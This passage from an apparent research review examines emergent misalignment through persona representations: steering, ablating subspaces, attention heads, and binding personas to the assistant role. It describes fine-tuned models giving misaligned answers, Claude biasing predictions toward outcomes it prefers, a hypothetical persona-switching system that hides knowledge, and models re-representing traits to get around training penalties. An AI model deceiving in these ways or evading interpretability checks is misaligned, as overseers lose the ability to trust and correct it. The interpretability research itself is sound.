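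Marks and colleagues think this supports treating training as a kind of conditioning, in which the model updates its representation of the assistant much as it would after reading a prompt. A prompt can't change any weights, so it can only work through existing connections. If training moves the model along the same direction, it may be producing a more lasting version of a change that a prompt could also make. But the two could produce the same activation through different computations. In the small maths model described earlier, examples in the prompt reproduced only part of the shift caused by reinforcement learning, so a match along one direction does not show that the whole change matches.

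Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that appears to represent how far the model is acting as an AI assistant. The usual assistant persona is at one extreme, close to the personas of helpful human professionals. Pushing the model the other way seems to make it stop presenting itself as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also make the model drift away from the assistant end.

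Lu and colleagues found the same axis in the base versions of the models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble assistants. This finding is more relevant to the mask picture than the experiments on emergent misalignment, most of which compare one chat model with another. It supports the view that post-training builds the assistant from a character representation the base model already has.

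The axis could still have different causes and effects in the two models. In a base model, the text so far should largely determine which character is speaking, while a chat model starts near the assistant end by default. The later layers of a chat model might also connect that end of the axis to refusals, formatting or beliefs about its developer in ways the base model does not. One could test this by moving both models the same distance along the axis on the same text and comparing how their predictions change. The backtracking experiment did this for another shared direction and found an effect in only one model.

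### Selecting a persona and changing a connection

In the persona selection model, emergent misalignment is an inference about who the assistant is. Suppose the model gives a helpful assistant a probability of 0.98 and a malicious one 0.02. Suppose also that the helpful assistant would write insecure code without being asked 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 50 percent of the time. After one such example, the probability of a malicious assistant is

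(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

After two independent examples of unrequested insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises from 0.02 to about 0.98. A malicious character behaves badly on many subjects, so the change spreads beyond code. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would provide it equally often, the example doesn't favor either character and the probability stays at 0.02. Marks and colleagues point out that this matches the results of inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to request the bad code. Models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned.

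The prediction doesn't hold in every model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational. Training on the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the educational version, so the educational framing did not reduce misalignment. The first training step on insecure code favored misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code, but that difference was no longer visible in the models' answers at the end of training.

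Even where the Bayesian description works well, something in the weights must carry out the selection. Suppose *v* is 1 when the text contains a villain and *a* is 1 when the assistant is answering. Before training, only a villain activates the toxic persona feature *t*, and *t* leads to both dangerous advice and insults. Training could make the assistant produce them in two ways:

| | Through the persona | Around the persona |
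|---|---|---|
| Toxic character is speaking | *t* = *v* + *a* | *t* = *v* |
| Dangerous advice | *t* | *t* + *a* |
| Insults | *t* | *t* + *a* |

When the assistant answers an ordinary question, *v* is 0 and *a* is 1, so both versions produce dangerous advice and insults. Both use only features that existed before training, joined by new connections. Most people would call the version that works through the persona selection. It needs only one new connection to produce everything the toxic character does. The other version needs a separate connection for each kind of misbehavior, so it is a less natural explanation of why narrow training has such broad effects.

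The usual steering tests do not distinguish these two networks. Adding *t* to the model before training produces dangerous advice and insults in either case, because the networks are still identical at that point. Subtracting 1 from *t* after training stops the misbehavior in both. In the first network this lowers *t* from 1 to 0, while in the second it lowers *t* from 0 to −1, which cancels the direct contribution from *a*. The experiments with the toxic persona latent therefore show that it can control the misbehavior, but they are weaker evidence that training caused the misbehavior through it.

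A better test is to set *t* to zero after training. This would stop the misbehavior in the first network but not in the second.

#### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations should reflect what the model had been told about the speaker. In each of four subject areas, he reduced these differences to a subspace with four dimensions out of 5,120. The subspaces from different areas had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. He fixed the shared subspace before looking at any misaligned model.

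He then removed or added activity in this subspace:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size throughout training | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the original chat model | Up to 45.4% |

When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by about 36 percent. This corresponds to setting *t* to zero, and it suggests that the persona subspace accounts for some of the effect but perhaps not most of it. Nadaf notes that the remainder could come from other routes or from a weakness in the intervention. He intervened at only a few layers, so the network may also have rebuilt the missing activity between those layers.

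Removing the subspace during training is less decisive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0. The misalignment rate of zero could mean that the intervention prevented a malicious assistant from forming, or that it made the model unable to represent any bad character.

In another test, Nadaf prevented the matrices that write into the model's activations from changing along the persona subspace during training. With this restriction, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without it. Training evidently did not need to write the persona direction straight into those matrices. Other weight changes could have activated existing connections that lead to that direction, or produced the behavior in another way.

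There is direct evidence that training can compensate when researchers interfere with a trait's direction. Nadaf cites Chen and colleagues, who penalised activity along a trait's direction during training and found that the model learned to represent the trait along different directions. He also cites *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 percent. This suggests a similar compensation, although the result comes from a single run of each kind.

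#### A few attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. To find the components involved in misalignment, they ranked each copy's attention heads by how much their output moved the original model toward misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

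They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original chat model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial copy, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports copy and from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies, those heads kept much of their effect on which prepared answers the models preferred. These tests used only nine questions, though the researchers sampled 16 answers to each in the head-replacement test.

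The heads could be performing the same computation as before on different inputs, or training could have changed the computation itself. Haseeb and Tahir point out that replacing a head's output also replaces the effects of any changes in earlier layers. So the result shows that much of the misbehavior passes through a few heads, but it doesn't identify which connections training changed.

#### Binding a character to the assistant

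Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, chosen to resemble pre-training text, for passages that activated their persona features. The documents that activated the features most included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic or mocking opinion pieces. If misalignment required only more exposure to such characters, training on these documents should have caused it.

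Training on lightly edited documents did not reliably produce misalignment. The best result was 4.6 percent misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, training on those pairs produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers, with less than 10 percent incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 percent misaligned answers at the same learning rate. So the content mattered, but it had more effect in the question-and-answer pairs, either because it took the form of an assistant's answers or because another model wrote the wording.

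Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pre-training to the role of the assistant. This is probably the most useful way to combine the descriptions of fine-tuning as selection and as rewiring, since both could describe the same update. Binding selects an existing persona by creating or strengthening a connection in the network between "the assistant is answering" and the features of that persona.

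Selection describes this case better than it describes the backtracking example, in which the direction had no effect in the base model. Adding the toxic persona latent or Nadaf's subspace to a chat model produced misalignment before any narrow training, so the connections from the persona to harmful answers must already have existed. The toxic persona latent also responds to characters in pre-training text, so narrow training plausibly reused an old representation and many of its old effects.

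This evidence mostly concerns changes from one chat model to another. Nadaf extracted his subspace from a chat model and says that extracting it from a base model, or from several stages of post-training, would be the most valuable next measurement. Without that measurement, we can't rule out that chat training helped create the subspace or gave it its influence over the assistant's answers.

### What a search for personas can miss

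The methods in these studies are better at finding old representations than new ones. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary learned from pre-training text, so a feature that first appeared during fine-tuning might have no latent of its own. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method only identifies existing features that became stronger or weaker. They also chose their candidates partly by searching descriptions for themes such as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm, which would favor features that people recognize.

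If reused representations are easier to interpret, the evidence from persona studies will favor the persona selection model too strongly. Marks and colleagues call this a possible streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

This worry is weaker when an intervention has a large effect. Suppose removing a known persona feature stopped 95 percent of the misaligned answers and removing a random feature of the same size stopped none. An unknown mechanism might still contribute, but most of its effect would have to depend on the known feature. Nadaf's 36 percent leaves much more room for an unknown mechanism to act independently. Vetter and colleagues report some stronger results. Subtracting one feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced misaligned answers to about 1 percent, although such subtraction can also cancel a direct route, as in the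 toy example.

The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature with the strongest effect failed to restore good behavior across all the subjects that Vetter and colleagues tested. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked very well. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. This suggests that the training strengthened bad characters and weakened the usual assistant, which again fits a change of persona.

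The misaligned models also do not behave exactly like any one persona. Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of bad answers that different models gave with the kinds that each latent produced. Different training sets led to different mixtures of bad answers, none of which matched those of a single latent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were more satirical, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a latent for understatement. A mixture of personas could explain this, but so could several changes in how features work together. Wang and colleagues think a full explanation may require analyzing circuits.

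### Agency outside the assistant

Persona studies can explain a lot about the assistant and still miss other influences on the model's choices. Marks and colleagues are uncertain whether all of a chat model's goal-directed behavior comes from the assistant persona. One way to look for another source is to have the chat model continue text outside the assistant's turn.

Without chat formatting, chat models often produce output much like a base model's. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats this way, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. They consider this evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because they see no sign of a separate agent that keeps pursuing its own goals when the assistant is absent.

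Another experiment had a different result. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the outcome. Heads meant calculating the probability of a dice roll, and tails meant writing code to help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, although it was completing the user's words. Across 50 versions of the test, it gave substantially higher probabilities to outcomes that led to tasks it preferred. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

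So post-training had changed what the network predicts even when the assistant isn't speaking. This counts against the idea that a chat model is simply its base model outside the assistant's turn. The kind of change responsible is less clear. The network itself might have acquired preferences, or it might have learned to tell stories that turn out well for the assistant. Marks and colleagues also suggest "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits affect the other characters the model writes. They do not think their observations do much to distinguish these explanations.

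A small mechanism for choosing personas could also make a system deceptive even if none of its personas is. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the Olympics. Bob would be honest, but the system would conceal information it could give as Alice. A researcher who studied each persona separately could miss the deception, because it would come from the mechanism that chooses between them.

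Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to make chat models less similar to their base models and to create more opportunities for agency to develop outside any persona. The persona selection model did not seem to them to become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they don't offer a measurement of its usefulness. They think the persona selection model could fail for systems trained on tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

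The experiments on emergent misalignment are weak evidence about such systems. Haseeb and Tahir trained each of their models for fewer than 400 updates, starting from a finished assistant. Wang and colleagues warn that their comparison was relatively easy because brief, narrow fine-tuning was likely to keep the model's representations similar. They expect that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.
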